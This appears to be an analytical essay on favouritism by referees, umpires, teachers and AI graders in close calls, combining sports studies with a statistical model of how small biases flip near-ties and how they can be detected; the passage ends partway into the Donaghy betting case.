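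Békés and colleagues found that the stoppage-time gap was only one second smaller in empty stadiums, and they conclude that the crowd is not the cause. But their estimate of that change has a standard error of five seconds, so closing the stadiums could have done anything from cutting the gap by 11 seconds to widening it by nine. Their result is good evidence that the home bias does not depend entirely on the crowd, but the crowd could still cause much of it. In Morabito and Scoppa's data, the home team's extra time over a trailing away team fell from 13 seconds with spectators to about eight without them, and that drop of about five seconds is well within the range.

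*Referee Bias in Football* reaches the opposite conclusion from the same closures. It compares added time with the amount expected from how long the ball was in play, and finds that referees favoured home teams only when fans were present, with the bias resuming once fans returned. The two results may be closer than they look. A fall in the bias from 13 seconds to five would be compatible with Békés and colleagues' estimate, and the remaining five seconds could be indistinguishable from zero in a smaller sample.

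Békés and colleagues propose that the host club, rather than the crowd, is the source of the bias. Its staff look after the referee on match day, and its players and manager argue with the referee during the match. The researchers tested this by comparing clubs of different standing. The gap was 23 seconds for clubs that finished in the top six and 11 seconds for the rest. It reached about 30 seconds when the best team in a league hosted the worst, and vanished when the worst hosted the best. Ranking clubs by revenue, squad value or past results gave similar answers. The researchers found no sign that referees who favoured big clubs were more likely to get prestigious European matches.

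The difference between clubs is well supported, but its cause is unclear. League position is a stand-in for influence, and nobody measured hospitality or pressure from star players. Referees might also add time because they are surprised to see a strong team losing. Butler and colleagues found no effect of pre-match expectations at the two international tournaments, which is weak evidence against that explanation.

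The benefit to a big club is also small. Békés and colleagues estimate that the extra time gives a trailing club a 0.7% chance of changing the result, and that a changed result is worth 1.3 points on average. They multiply this by 38 matches to get nearly 0.4 points a season, which assumes that the club trails by a goal at home in every match. If that happened four times a season, the club would gain about 0.04 points.

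### The last two minutes of NBA games

Since March 2015 the NBA has published a review of its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of close games (those within five points). The reviews cover fouls and other violations that referees called and notable ones they missed. By June 2018 the league had reviewed 26,822 plays from 1,476 games and judged 8.2% of the decisions wrong, or about one and a half per game, according to The Pudding's *NBA Last Two Minute Report* (2017, later updated).

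Pelechrinis (2022), in *Implicit Biases in Refereeing*, used these reviews to look for home bias from 2015 to 2022. He counted the errors that helped the home team, subtracted those that hurt it, and simulated what the difference would be if referees made errors at their usual rates regardless of venue. The actual difference was about 146 decisions more favourable to home teams than the simulated one. If close games were as common throughout the period as in The Pudding's count, home teams got roughly one extra favourable error for every 20 to 25 close games.

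The reviews cover no lopsided games, so they can't show whether bias is greater in close ones. They do allow a comparison between the regular season and the playoffs, where the stakes are higher because a few losses end a team's year. Between 2015 and 2019, the home team's edge was 1.5 percentage points in the regular season and 9.4 points in the playoffs. From 2020 to 2022, it was too small to distinguish from zero in either. Empty arenas and a new rule that lets coaches challenge a call may be part of the reason.

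Other analyses of the reviews disagree about whether there was much home bias at all. The Pudding's *Do NBA refs favor the home team?* looked at an early set of 13,658 decisions and found a small home edge in correct calls, wrong calls and missed violations. Errors helped 19 of the 30 teams at home and hurt nine, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time. Gong's *The Effect of the Crowd on Home Bias* (2022) compared regular-season games from 2017 to 2020 with the following season's games in empty arenas, and found that crowds did not make referees treat home and away teams differently. Békés and colleagues point out that Gong found no home bias even before the arenas closed, so the closures had none to remove. An edge as small as the one Pelechrinis reports for the regular season is easy to miss in a few seasons of data.

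Belasen, Belasen and Olbrecht (2025) report in *With the Game on the (Betting) Line* that referees made 23% fewer incorrect calls for visiting underdogs, and 42% fewer for home underdogs, than for opponents favoured by the betting odds. "For" is ambiguous, but Edelstein (2025), in *Study*, a news article about the research, takes it to mean "against", which would mean that referees favour the weaker team. This fits the finding by Price and colleagues that NBA referees favour teams that are behind. In European football, by contrast, the strongest clubs get the most help. Belasen and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

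### Pressure and scrutiny

A decisive moment gives people more reason to put pressure on the referee, and also more reason to check what the referee did. Moskowitz and Wertheim (2011), in *It’s official*, an excerpt from *Scorecasting*, describe a referee who weighs the benefit of favouring the home team against the risk to reputation, criticism in the media and a reprimand from the league. Butler and colleagues put a similar trade-off into a formula for how long a referee lets play continue beyond the announced minimum:

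*t* = ln(*b*/*c*) / (1 + ρ).

Here *b* is what the referee gains from letting play go on, *c* is the scale of the complaints about doing so, and ρ is how heavily the referee discounts the future. *b* and *c* affect the referee's behaviour only through their ratio. If a tense finish doubles both, the referee behaves as before, so we cannot predict from theory alone whether close contests bring more favouritism or less.

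The Spanish matches are the best evidence that pressure outweighs scrutiny in close matches, because the bias appeared only at one-goal margins and grew with the value of a win. The NBA playoffs before 2020 also support this view. Premier League matches and baseball suggest the opposite, since the help for big clubs was missing from close games and umpires' racial bias vanishes on decisive pitches. Cricket offers indirect evidence that scrutiny reduces bias. *Can Awareness Reduce (and Reverse) Identity-Driven Bias in Judgement?* (Chowdhury, Jewell and Singleton, 2024) studied the return of home-nation umpires during the pandemic, after years in which neutral umpires had replaced them because of their bias. Under close public attention and with modern technology, the home umpires no longer favoured their own side, and some evidence suggests that they overcompensated.

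These cases differ partly in how easily others can check the decision. Cameras can expose a wrong strike call but not a wrong amount of stoppage time, so a referee who adds 13 seconds too many runs little risk even with millions watching. The playoffs do not fit this explanation, since the league was already reviewing those calls and publishing the results. Scrutiny can also be uneven. Békés and colleagues suggest that a mistake over lost time may go unnoticed when it hurts a small club but draw heavy media coverage when it hurts a big one. A referee who wants to avoid criticism would then have a reason to favour the big club, especially in a close match.

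## How much can a grader change by deciding only the near-ties?

The effect of a small bias depends on how often the two sides are nearly equal. The two-point bias in the opening example can change many verdicts if most pairs of answers are within two points of each other, but hardly any if they are usually twenty points apart. A simple model gives the number of verdicts such a bias flips and the resulting loss of quality.

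### One comparison

Let *D* be the merit of answer A minus the merit of answer B. Across many comparisons, *D* varies with a standard deviation of *s*, and its density *f* describes how common each value is. The number *f*(0) therefore measures how thickly the comparisons cluster around a dead heat. A fair grader picks A whenever *D* is above 0, while a grader that gives A a bonus of *b* picks A whenever *D* is above −*b*. They disagree only when B is better by less than the bonus. For a small bias, the share of verdicts that flip is about

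*b* × *f*(0).

Each flip gives the user the worse answer, but never one that is worse by more than *b*. The gaps in the flipped comparisons range almost evenly from zero to *b*, so the average cost of a flip is about *b*/2. The merit lost per comparison is therefore about

*b*² × *f*(0) / 2.

The number of outcomes a biased grader changes grows in proportion to the bias, and the loss of quality grows with the square of the bias. Halving the bias therefore halves the number of changed outcomes but removes three quarters of the loss.

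Suppose *D* follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so A and B are equally good on average. Then *f*(0) is about 0.4/*s*. If *s* is 20 points, the two-point bias equals 0.1*s*. A's share of wins rises from 50% to 54%, and the loss is 0.002*s*, or 0.04 points per comparison. Always picking the better answer gains 0.4*s*, or 8 points, over tossing a coin, so the bias removes only 0.5% of that gain.

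| Bias | A's share of wins | Merit lost per comparison | Share of the grader's benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1*s* | 54% | 0.002*s* | 0.5% |
| 0.25*s* | 60% | 0.012*s* | 3% |
| 0.5*s* | 69% | 0.047*s* | 12% |
| 1*s* | 84% | 0.157*s* | 39% |

The effect depends on the size of the bias relative to the usual difference between answers. If the answers are more alike and *s* is only 4 points, the same two-point bias equals 0.5*s*, and A wins 69% of the time. If B is better by one standard deviation on average, near-ties are rarer, and a bias of 0.1*s* raises A's share of wins only from 16% to 18%.

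The square in the formula comes from assuming that tiny gaps are about as common as slightly larger ones. Audibert and Tsybakov give a more general version in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (2007). They study programs that estimate the probability that a case belongs to one of two classes and choose the likelier class. A near-tie is then a case with a probability close to one half. They assume that the share of cases within *t* of one half, leaving out exact ties, is at most *C* × *t*ᵅ, where *C* is a constant and a higher α means fewer near-ties. If the program's estimates are never off by more than δ, it can choose wrongly only within δ of one half, and its extra error is at most 2*C* × δ¹⁺ᵅ.

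When α is 1, the limit on the loss grows with the square of δ. When α is 2, near-ties are scarcer and the limit grows with the cube. When α is 0, near-ties are unrestricted and the loss can grow in proportion to δ. In every case the limit on the loss has one more power of δ than the limit on the number of flips, so a small bias affects the winners more than the quality. Exact ties are the extreme case. If 20% of pairs are exactly equal and a fair grader splits them evenly, the slightest preference for A raises A's win rate by ten percentage points without lowering quality.

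### The most a tie band allows

Suppose a rule lets the grader follow its own preference only inside a tie band and requires the correct verdict everywhere else. If the band holds a share *p* of all comparisons and A deserves to win half of those, always picking A in the band raises A's share of wins by *p*/2. No preference for A, however strong, can raise it further. With a normal distribution, a band that holds 10% of comparisons extends about 0.13*s* on either side of zero. Always picking A inside it adds five percentage points to A's share of wins and loses 0.8% of the grader's benefit.

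Tossing a coin inside the band would lose exactly as much answer quality as the biased grader does. Both get half of the band wrong, but the coin's errors hurt both sides equally, while the biased grader's errors all hurt B. Someone who checks only the grader's accuracy, or the average quality of the answers it picks, can't tell the biased grader from the coin.

The most a grader can change by deciding only near-ties is small only if the band of near-ties is narrow. When coarse scores tie 67% of pairs, as in Landesberg's data, a tie-break that always favoured one side could raise that side's share by up to 33 points. Even if the tied pairs were the 67% closest in quality, always picking the same side would lose 38% of the grader's benefit, assuming quality differences are normally distributed.

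A grader with plenty of discretion may also use little of it to favour one side. *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?* (2026) examines pitches at the border of the strike zone in South Korea's top baseball league, where an automated system replaced the umpires' judgment. Before the change, umpires were 0.15 percentage points more likely to call a strike against a home batter than against a visiting one. This difference favours visiting batters, but it is small enough to be chance, even with about 200,000 pitches in the analysis.

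### Choosing the best of several answers

When a grader picks the best of *n* answers, only the answers near the top matter, and these get closer in quality as *n* grows. If quality is normally distributed, the expected gap between the best two answers is 1.13 standard deviations with two answers, 0.73 with four and 0.57 with eight. The chance that the best two are within a tenth of a standard deviation of each other rises from about 6% with two answers to about 14% with eight.

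Suppose the grader gives a bonus of a tenth of a standard deviation to whichever answer comes first in the prompt. With two candidates, the first answer's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 53%. With eight, it rises from 12.5% to about 14%, which is a smaller change in percentage points but a larger one in proportion. The loss of quality is negligible in both cases. It would be larger if the candidates were very similar, because the same bonus would be bigger relative to their differences.

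### Adding many calls into one result

The same reasoning applies to a whole contest if the final margin takes the place of *D*. Biased calls that add *m* points to the home team's margin change the winner only when the home team would otherwise have lost by less than *m*. The change in its chance of winning is therefore about

*m* × *g*(0),

where *g*(0) is the density of final margins at zero. A bias that appears only in close contests has more effect than its average over all games suggests, so *m* should be the shift in games that would otherwise end nearly level.

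A bias that is hard to notice in single verdicts can decide a contest that adds up many of them. If a grader picks chatbot A over an equally good chatbot B 54% of the time, A wins a majority of 12 independent comparisons about 61% of the time (splitting drawn contests evenly). With 80 comparisons, the number of questions in MT-bench, that rises to about 76%. Adding questions makes the grader more likely to wrongly rank A above B, because the expected effect of the bias grows in proportion to the number of verdicts, while chance variation grows only with its square root.

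### Basketball

According to Slow Boring, Moskowitz and Wertheim estimated that referee bias gave NBA home teams more than 2.5 points per game in the 2000s, or three quarters of the home advantage. The whole advantage would then be about 3.3 points. Home teams won 60% of regular-season games from 1999 to 2009, ten percentage points above even, so each point of margin added about three percentage points to the chance of winning. On this estimate, referee bias raised an evenly matched home team's chance from 50% to between 57% and 58%.

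Price and colleagues found a much smaller effect. The New Republic reports that playing at home rather than away raised a team's chance of winning by about 2.2 percentage points through bias in turnovers and another 2.5 through bias in fouls. Home teams won 60% of games and visitors 40%, so turnovers account for about a ninth of the 20-point difference, and turnovers and fouls together for just under a quarter. The turnover bias added only about a third of a point per game to the home team's final margin. In the playoffs, the researchers found no bias in fouls, but the effect of turnovers nearly doubled and the total stayed close to five percentage points.

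The estimates differ partly because Moskowitz and Wertheim attributed the whole difference in free throws between home and visiting teams to the referees, while Price and colleagues subtracted the effect of better play. Their turnover figure is therefore more convincing, but it leaves out most of a referee's other decisions.

More recent games show that fouls can matter a lot even when they favour neither team on average. In *Quantifying Officiating Impact in the NBA*, Duma and Benaharon (2026) added up the changes in estimated winning chance at every foul from the 2021–22 season to 2024–25. The changes totalled about 109 percentage points per regular-season game, regardless of which team they helped. They mostly cancelled out, leaving the home team an average net gain of 0.1 percentage points in 4,876 regular-season games and 3.4 in 356 playoff games. Duma and Benaharon stress that they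 measure impact rather than bias, since a correct call can move the odds as much as a wrong one. Still, the regular-season average makes a large home bias in fouls unlikely, unless unbiased calls would have lowered the home team's chances.

### Baseball

Baseball analysts usually count ten extra runs as one extra win, which implies that the distribution of run margins has a density of about 0.1 per run at zero. Home teams win about 54% of games, so the home advantage to explain is about four percentage points.

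Beyond the Box Score's *Strike Zone a Marginal Component of Home Field Advantage* assigned a run value to every wrong ball or strike call from 2008 to 2010. Home pitchers came out 0.119 runs ahead of visiting pitchers per 150 called pitches. A game has about that many, but each team throws only half of them, so the margin shifts by about 0.06 runs. At 0.1 wins per run, that adds 0.6 percentage points to the home team's chance of winning, or 15% of the home advantage, close to the article's own figure of 16%. In the comments on Sabermetric Research's *"Scorecasting:" is home field advantage just biased officiating?* (2011), a similar estimate fell from 30% to 15% after the blog's writer noticed that it had not been halved.

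*Scorecasting* itself gives a higher figure of 7.3 runs per home team per season. It compares this with a total home surplus of 10.5 runs, which would make umpires responsible for about 70% of the home advantage. Sabermetric Research objects that 10.5 is far too low, partly because a home team that is ahead does not bat in the last inning and so scores fewer runs. Converting the 7.3 runs to wins with the ten-run rule avoids this problem. It gives 0.73 wins over 81 home games, or 0.9 percentage points, which is less than a quarter of the home advantage. The 7.3 runs cover only pitches that could end a batter's turn, so the full effect of the umpire's calls could be larger.

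Walsh found a still larger effect. According to The Hardball Times, he estimated that the smaller strike zone for visiting pitchers explains "a little more than a third" of the home advantage. That would require a shift of about 0.14 runs per game, more than twice Beyond the Box Score's figure. Valparaiso University's *Bias at the Plate* describes a study of the 2010 to 2019 seasons that found umpires gave the home team one or two questionable pitches per game. If that is a net figure and each call is worth an eighth of a run, the effect is between 1.3 and 2.5 percentage points. Estimates of the strike zone's share of the home advantage therefore range from about 15% to more than half.

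All these conversions use average values, which may be too low for the games that matter most. The Hardball Times found that when the first pitch to a batter was inside the zone, umpires wrongly called it a ball 0.7 percentage points less often for home pitchers than for visitors. In close ninth innings, the gap was 2.6 points. Those innings scored 2.7 on the article's index of how much each situation matters, where the average is 1. But they supplied only 2.5% of the pitches, so weighting the bias by importance raises the overall figure by about an eighth.

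Some of the ninth-inning gap may not be bias. A reader of the article pointed out that home managers often use their best relief pitcher in a tied ninth inning, while visiting managers save theirs for later. Crowds may also contribute to the gap. *Attendance and Home Team Bias in Major League Baseball Umpire Decisions*, which covers 22,738 games from 2015 to 2024, finds that home bias measured in runs rises as the ballpark fills up, with no systematic bias when attendance is negligible.

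Home bias largely cancels out over a full season because every team plays half its games at home, but differences between teams do not. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that calls overturned on challenge in 2026 gained Cincinnati a net 16.8 runs and lost Cleveland 13.4. By the ten-run rule, that is 1.7 wins gained and 1.3 lost. If an AI grader always prefers the same author's answers, its bias doesn't cancel out either, much as home bias wouldn't if one team always played at home.

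### Checking the estimate against the score

A conversion can also be checked against actual game results. Moskowitz and Wertheim calculated that home teams in hockey gain a quarter of a goal per game from penalties, because a penalty leaves the visitors a player short. They concluded that this explains more than 80% of the home advantage. Sabermetric Research looked up the 2008–09 season and found that the average team, in its home games, scored 35 goals with an extra player and conceded 30 when the visitors had one. Over 41 home games, that difference is about an eighth of a goal per game, half of what Moskowitz and Wertheim calculated.

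With equal numbers on the ice, home teams outscored visitors by 124 to 110. Penalties therefore account directly for about a quarter of the home advantage in goals, and part of that quarter must come from home teams playing better. Sabermetric Research doubts that visitors could be outscored by that much at equal strength just because they played cautiously to avoid penalties.

### When the model fails

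A small bias flips only near-ties, and estimating their number from the overall spread can be badly wrong if the gaps between answers aren't normally distributed. Suppose one answer in each pair is right and the other wrong, so that A is 20 points better in half of the comparisons and 20 points worse in the rest. The standard deviation is 20 points, for which the table gives 4% of verdicts flipped by a two-point bias. The bias would actually flip none, because no pair is within two points.

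If a certificate requires 60 points, a two-point bonus lets through candidates who deserve 58 or 59. They are only slightly worse than candidates who just pass on merit, but they receive the same certificate. An all-or-nothing training reward works the same way. When each wrong verdict does a fixed amount of harm, the total harm grows in proportion to the bias rather than to its square. The same is true for the side that deserved to win. If an 80-point answer beats an 81-point one, the user loses little, but the author of the better answer loses the whole prize.

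The model also assumes that the grader judges clear cases correctly. Random misjudgments don't change the basic pattern, although they can reduce the grader's benefit far more than the bias does. Suppose the grader misreads *D* by a random amount with the same standard deviation as *D*. It then picks the better answer 75% of the time, and the noise removes 29% of its benefit. Adding a bias of 0.1*s* moves A's share by 2.8 percentage points and removes only 0.25% of the remaining benefit.

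Errors on clear cases do much more damage when they all favour the same side. A grader that is fair in 92% of comparisons but picks A in the other 8% regardless of merit would raise A's share to 54%, the same share as with a bias of 0.1*s*. But it would lose 8% of its benefit, compared with 0.5% under the 0.1*s* bias, because many of the answers it wrongly rejects are much better than A's.

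## How can favouritism on close calls be detected?

A single close call cannot show that a grader is biased, because either verdict would have been reasonable. If a grader's two-point preference for A raises A's share of wins from 50% to 54%, a single win for A is 1.08 times as likely with this grader as with a fair one, which is very weak evidence of bias. But 540 wins for A in 1,000 comparisons are about 25 times as likely with the biased grader as with the fair one.

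Researchers therefore have to detect favouritism statistically, and the hard part is usually working out what a fair official would have done. When a camera or a later review shows the right answer, they can check whether the errors help one side more than the other. If nobody knows the right answer, they can use decisions that leave officials little discretion as a control, as in the study of basketball turnovers. They can also use how leagues assign officials, or the distribution of the marks a grader gives.

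### Random assignment of officials

*Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2007) tests whether baseball umpires favour pitchers of their own race or ethnicity. It uses random assignment, which allows fair comparisons between officials. Umpires travel in crews of four, the league assigns the crews to ballparks at random, and each member works behind the plate every fourth game. As a check, the researchers compared how often the umpire matched only the home team's starting pitcher in race or ethnicity (18.7% of games) and how often only the visiting team's (19.0%).

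*Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* (Birnbaum, 2010) reproduces the study's strike rates for 2004 to 2006, which show how the comparison works.

| Strikes as a share of called pitches | White pitchers | Hispanic pitchers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White umpires | 32.06% | 31.47% | 0.59 points |
| Hispanic umpires | 31.91% | 31.80% | 0.11 points |

The first row alone doesn't show bias, since white pitchers may have thrown more strikes. But Hispanic umpires saw much the same pitchers, so a difference in skill should have produced about the same gap in the second row. The remaining 0.48 points could come from bias or from chance. Hispanic umpires judged Hispanic pitchers only 7,323 times, so the standard error of that one strike rate is more than half a point.

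The comparison also can't identify who is biased. White umpires may favour white pitchers, Hispanic umpires may favour Hispanic ones, or both.

### Scores that pile up just above a pass mark

When a fixed mark decides who passes, a grader's generosity can show up in the distribution of marks, even if nobody regrades the papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues studied New York's Regents exams, the state's high school exit exams, when schools graded their own students. Andrews (2016) reports in *Stanford study reveals why teachers inflated test scores on New York exam* that on the English exam, students were five times as likely to score 65, the minimum pass, as 64, and on the history exam they were 14 times as likely.

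Students' knowledge does not jump at the pass mark of 65, so the number of students at each mark should change smoothly there. A researcher can fit a curve to the number of students at marks well away from 65, extend it through the pass mark, and use it to estimate how many students are missing just below 65 and how many extra students are at 65. Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the thresholds.

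A made-up example shows how 40% can produce a ratio as large as five to one. Suppose 100 students deserve each mark from 60 to 65, and teachers raise 40% of those below 65 to exactly 65. That leaves 60 students on 64 and puts 300 on 65. Two thirds of the students on 65 did not earn it, but you can't tell from a mark of 65 whether a particular student did.

A scoring scale that makes some marks hard to obtain could also leave a gap below the threshold. That explanation is unlikely here because, according to the Fordham Institute's *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*, the tampering appeared to end soon after the state moved to centralised grading.

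A pile-up shows only leniency toward borderline students in general, so detecting favouritism requires looking at who received the extra points. Dee and colleagues found that teachers were more likely to raise a borderline score if the student was otherwise a high achiever. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10.

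### How many calls does a test need?

Statisticians often plan a test so that a fair grader fails it only 5% of the time (the significance level) and a grader with a bias of the expected size fails it 80% of the time (the power). If a fair grader would favour each side in half of the calls, the number of calls needed is roughly

2 / *d*²,

where *d* is the shift away from one half. A one-point shift, from 50% to 51%, needs about 19,600 calls. A four-point shift needs about 1,240. Umpires in the gambler's fallacy study averaged nearly 12,000 calls over five seasons, so even that record is too short to reliably expose a one-point lean in a single umpire. Pooling the whole league's calls helps only if many umpires lean the same way.

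These figures also assume that researchers know the fair share in advance. If they have to estimate it from a second group, such as visiting pitchers, they need about four times as many calls in total.

Testing only the near-ties greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed, because the clear cases add chance variation but no information about the bias. In the earlier model, the gaps in merit had a standard deviation of 20 points, so about a fifth of comparisons have a gap of five points or less. The two-point preference changes verdicts only in this group, so the overall shift of four percentage points in A's win rate becomes a shift of 20 within the group, from 50% to 70%. Detecting a shift that large takes only about 50 near-ties, and about 240 comparisons will contain that many.

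The saving depends on measuring closeness independently of the grader. The grader's own scores already include A's two-point bonus. If a researcher selected the comparisons in which those scores were within five points of each other, the selection would centre on the point where the biased grader switches from B to A. A would win about half of the selected comparisons, and the researcher would miss the bias.

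An independent measure also has to be reasonably accurate. If it were no better than picking comparisons at random, A would win 54% of the selected fifth. The researcher would then need about 1,240 selected comparisons, and so 6,200 in total, which is five times as many as with no selection.

A league that tests many officials at once will also flag some fair ones by chance. If it tests 80 fair umpires at the 5% level, it will wrongly suspect about four of them, so it needs a stricter threshold or fresh data on the umpires it flags.

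### Do umpires favour pitchers of their own race?

Parsons and colleagues studied 1.13 million called pitches from 2004 to 2006. Umpires called strikes on 32.1% of them when the pitcher shared their race or ethnicity and on 31.5% when he did not. Part of that difference would exist without favouritism, because white pitchers got more strikes from every group of umpires and 87% of umpires were white. The researchers therefore gave each pitcher, batter and umpire an individual baseline (a fixed effect) and adjusted for the count, the inning, the score and home advantage. After these adjustments, a match in race or ethnicity added 0.27 percentage points to the chance of a strike. Chance alone would produce a result that strong about 12% of the time.

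The researchers suspected that the average hid a difference between umpires who expected someone to check their calls and umpires who did not. By 2003 the league had installed QuesTec, a four-camera system that recorded each pitch's location, in 11 of its 30 ballparks. If more than 10% of an umpire's calls differed from the QuesTec record, the league considered the performance substandard, and the umpire could lose a promotion or a place in the postseason. Because crews rotated, nearly every umpire worked in parks with and without QuesTec.

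In parks without QuesTec, a match raised the chance of a strike by 0.63 percentage points. In parks with it, the estimate was minus 0.35 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern was similar for attendance and the importance of the pitch. A match raised the chance of a strike by 0.84 points in games that filled less than about 70% of the seats, but had no effect in fuller ones. It raised the chance by 0.46 points when the call could not end the batter's turn, and had no effect when it could.

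Those three measures of scrutiny are almost unrelated, so a single fluke is unlikely to explain all three results. But the researchers could not tell whether umpires feared exposure or just concentrated harder on important pitches, because important pitches also tend to get more scrutiny.

In the published version of *Strike Three*, which uses data up to 2008, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) add that pitchers who expected bias adapted by throwing pitches that left the umpire less to judge, such as fastballs over the plate. Michael Wenz, who reviewed the dispute for Baseball Prospectus, reports that pitchers who matched the umpire threw to the edges of the zone more often in parks without QuesTec. Like visiting basketball players avoiding risky moves, these choices would hide some of the bias, because pitches over the plate, though easier to hit, earn more called strikes.

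The evidence for an effect on results is less convincing. In the 2007 version, a match raised a home team's chance of winning by slightly over four percentage points, but the estimate was borderline statistically significant. The extra strikes can explain very little of that increase. At 0.27 percentage points per call, a team gains about one strike every five games, which by the usual run values adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to its chance of winning. Pitchers' adaptation would have to account for nearly all the rest.

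The raw results are also lopsided. Home teams won 55.6% of games when only their own pitcher matched the umpire, and 53.8% when both pitchers or neither did. They won the same 53.8% when only the visiting pitcher matched, although a biased umpire should have lowered their win rate in those games.

### What the critics changed

Birnbaum questioned the statistical model's assumption that white, Hispanic and Black umpires are equally biased. The model adds the same amount to the strike rate whenever umpire and pitcher match in race or ethnicity. Birnbaum approximately reproduced the analysis of poorly attended games and found a match effect of 0.76 percentage points. If all umpires were equally biased, 2,891 of the 539,198 called pitches were undeserved strikes, and white pitchers received 2,864 of them. But the strike rates also fit the assumption that white umpires were fair and only Hispanic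 and Black umpires were biased. In that case, bias affected just 106 pitches, and minority pitchers gained from it overall.

Birnbaum also showed that the result depends on very few umpires. His data included six whom he classed as Hispanic or Black. When he removed one particular umpire, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and when he removed three, it almost vanished. Removing the people who best fit a pattern will weaken any pattern, so this does not refute the finding, but it makes it risky to generalise from these umpires to others. In the full 2004–2006 data, Hispanic and Black umpires judging pitchers of their own group made only about 9,000 of the 1.1 million calls. He accepts that there is some evidence of bias, but not that anyone can tell which umpires are biased or how many pitches the bias affects.

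In *Further Examination of Potential Discrimination Among MLB Umpires*, Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2012) studied 8.3 million pitches from 1997 to 2008, comparing whole pitching appearances rather than single pitches. The strike rate appeared to be 0.6 percentage points higher when the umpire and pitcher were of the same race, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for each pitcher's and umpire's usual strike rate.

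Tainsky and colleagues then reanalysed Parsons and colleagues' data. One change was to class the umpire Laz Diaz as Hispanic, where the original study had classed him as Black. Diaz made about a quarter of all the calls by Black umpires under the original coding, or a third of those by Hispanic umpires under the new one. Reclassifying him reduced the match effect in low-scrutiny conditions from 0.89 to 0.68 points.

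The change that mattered most was giving each pitcher, batter and umpire one baseline instead of two. Parsons and colleagues had used separate baselines for parks with and without QuesTec. QuesTec reduced the match effect by 1.03 points with two baselines, but by only 0.18 points with one, and the smaller reduction was no longer significant.

Tainsky and colleagues argue that using two baselines treats one pitcher as two players, and that the same logic would require separate baselines for home games and for every count. Wenz sees a case for two baselines, because players and umpires may not all have reacted to the cameras in the same way. The pitcher Tom Glavine, for example, complained that QuesTec had forced him to change his style because umpires stopped calling strikes on the corners. If the second baseline were unnecessary, the two estimates should also be closer than they are, given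 their standard errors. This supports Parsons and colleagues, but with so few minority umpires, those standard errors may be too small.

The reanalysis weakens the evidence that umpires are more even-handed on important pitches much less than it weakens the evidence about the cameras. Under every combination of coding and baselines, the match effect was nearly 0.6 points smaller on pitches that could end the batter's turn. The attendance effect weakened but stayed significant in most versions. Tainsky and colleagues could not check either pattern in their own longer dataset because it did not include the count or the attendance.

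They also looked for the adaptation by pitchers in 952,375 pitches from 2007 and 2008. They defined the edge of the zone as the places where umpires as a group called strikes 40% to 60% of the time. This definition hardly depends on any single umpire's calls, but it would be affected by a bias that all umpires share. Pitchers threw to the edge no more often when they matched the umpire, and if anything slightly less often, which is the opposite of what Parsons and colleagues had reported.

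Jeff Hamrick and John Rasp went further back, analysing more than 13 million pitches from 1989 to 2010. According to Baseball Prospectus, they tested whether the strike rate depended on the combination of the umpire's race, the player's race and the situation, for batters as well as pitchers. They found no significant effect for any combination of all three. Latin umpires called fewer strikes when QuesTec was present, whoever was pitching, and an analysis that ignores such habits could mistake them for favouritism. White umpires also called relatively more strikes for white pitchers and against white batters, but favouring their own group would not produce both patterns. Hamrick and Rasp did not publish the estimates for the three-way combinations, so readers can't tell whether the effects were near zero or only imprecisely estimated.

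None of these strike-rate comparisons isolates close calls. A direct test would compare pitches in the same place from pitchers who do and don't match the umpire. Mills says in a comment on the Baseball Prospectus review that he fitted such models to later data and found no significant effect. By then cameras tracked every pitch in every park, so Parsons and colleagues would also have expected no effect. A small bias in the mid-2000s remains possible but poorly supported, and the data include too few minority umpires to settle the matter.

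### Fouls and missed fouls in basketball

Price and Wolfers (2007), in *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, used a similar design and found a clearer result. The NBA assigns its three-person crews almost arbitrarily, and players received more fouls from crews of the opposite race than from crews of their own. The effect was large enough to change how often predominantly Black teams won. But the researchers did not know which referee had called each foul, so they could only relate each player's fouls in a game to the number of white referees on the court. Later work with the same design found no such bias in the 2007 to 2010 seasons.

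*In-Group Favoritism and Peer Effects in Wrongful Acquittals* (Mocan and Osborne-Christenson, 2022) fills that gap with the league's reviews of the last two minutes of close games. Two groups of research assistants watched the videos and identified the referee responsible for each decision. The final data covers 15,978 decisions by 81 referees in 1,482 games from 2015 to 2019, and includes the league's verdict on whether each decision was correct.

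There was no sign that referees called more fouls on players of another race, or made more mistaken calls against them. The bias appeared in the fouls that referees let pass, so a study that counted only called fouls would have missed it. When a referee did not blow the whistle, the decision was 2.2 percentage points more likely to be a mistake if the player who might have committed a foul was of the referee's own race. The average error rate for these non-calls was 8.5%.

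Mocan and Osborne-Christenson think the difference reflects how errors affect referees' careers. Referees who called more non-existent fouls were less likely to get playoff games, while missed fouls did not affect their chances. That may be right, but their data is much better suited to finding bias in missed fouls, because it contains about 1,090 of them and only about 160 wrong foul calls. By a rough calculation, the test on wrong foul calls could reliably detect only a difference of five or six percentage points, which is as large as the whole error rate, so it would probably not have detected a bias like the one in missed fouls.

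Splitting the data by each referee's race and the race of their colleagues makes the samples even smaller. Black referees favoured Black players in the fouls they missed unless both colleagues were white, while white referees favoured white players only when both colleagues were Black.

The league's verdicts are also an imperfect standard for close calls. Its reviewers mark a decision as wrong only on "clear and conclusive video evidence". If the video leaves room for doubt, the decision counts as correct whichever way it went. The known errors therefore come from plays that were hard to judge at full speed but clear on replay. The reviews would find no errors by a referee who favoured one side only on plays that stay ambiguous even in slow motion.

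### What the Donaghy inquiry could establish

Tim Donaghy, an NBA referee for 13 years, pleaded guilty in 2007 to crimes connected with betting on basketball. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he had bet on NBA games for about four years, including games he officiated, and around December 2006 he began taking cash for his predictions. Harvard Law School's *2007 NBA Ref Scandal Back in Play* (2019) puts the fee at $2,000 for each correct pick, with no penalty for a wrong one. Donaghy denied making calls to help his picks win.

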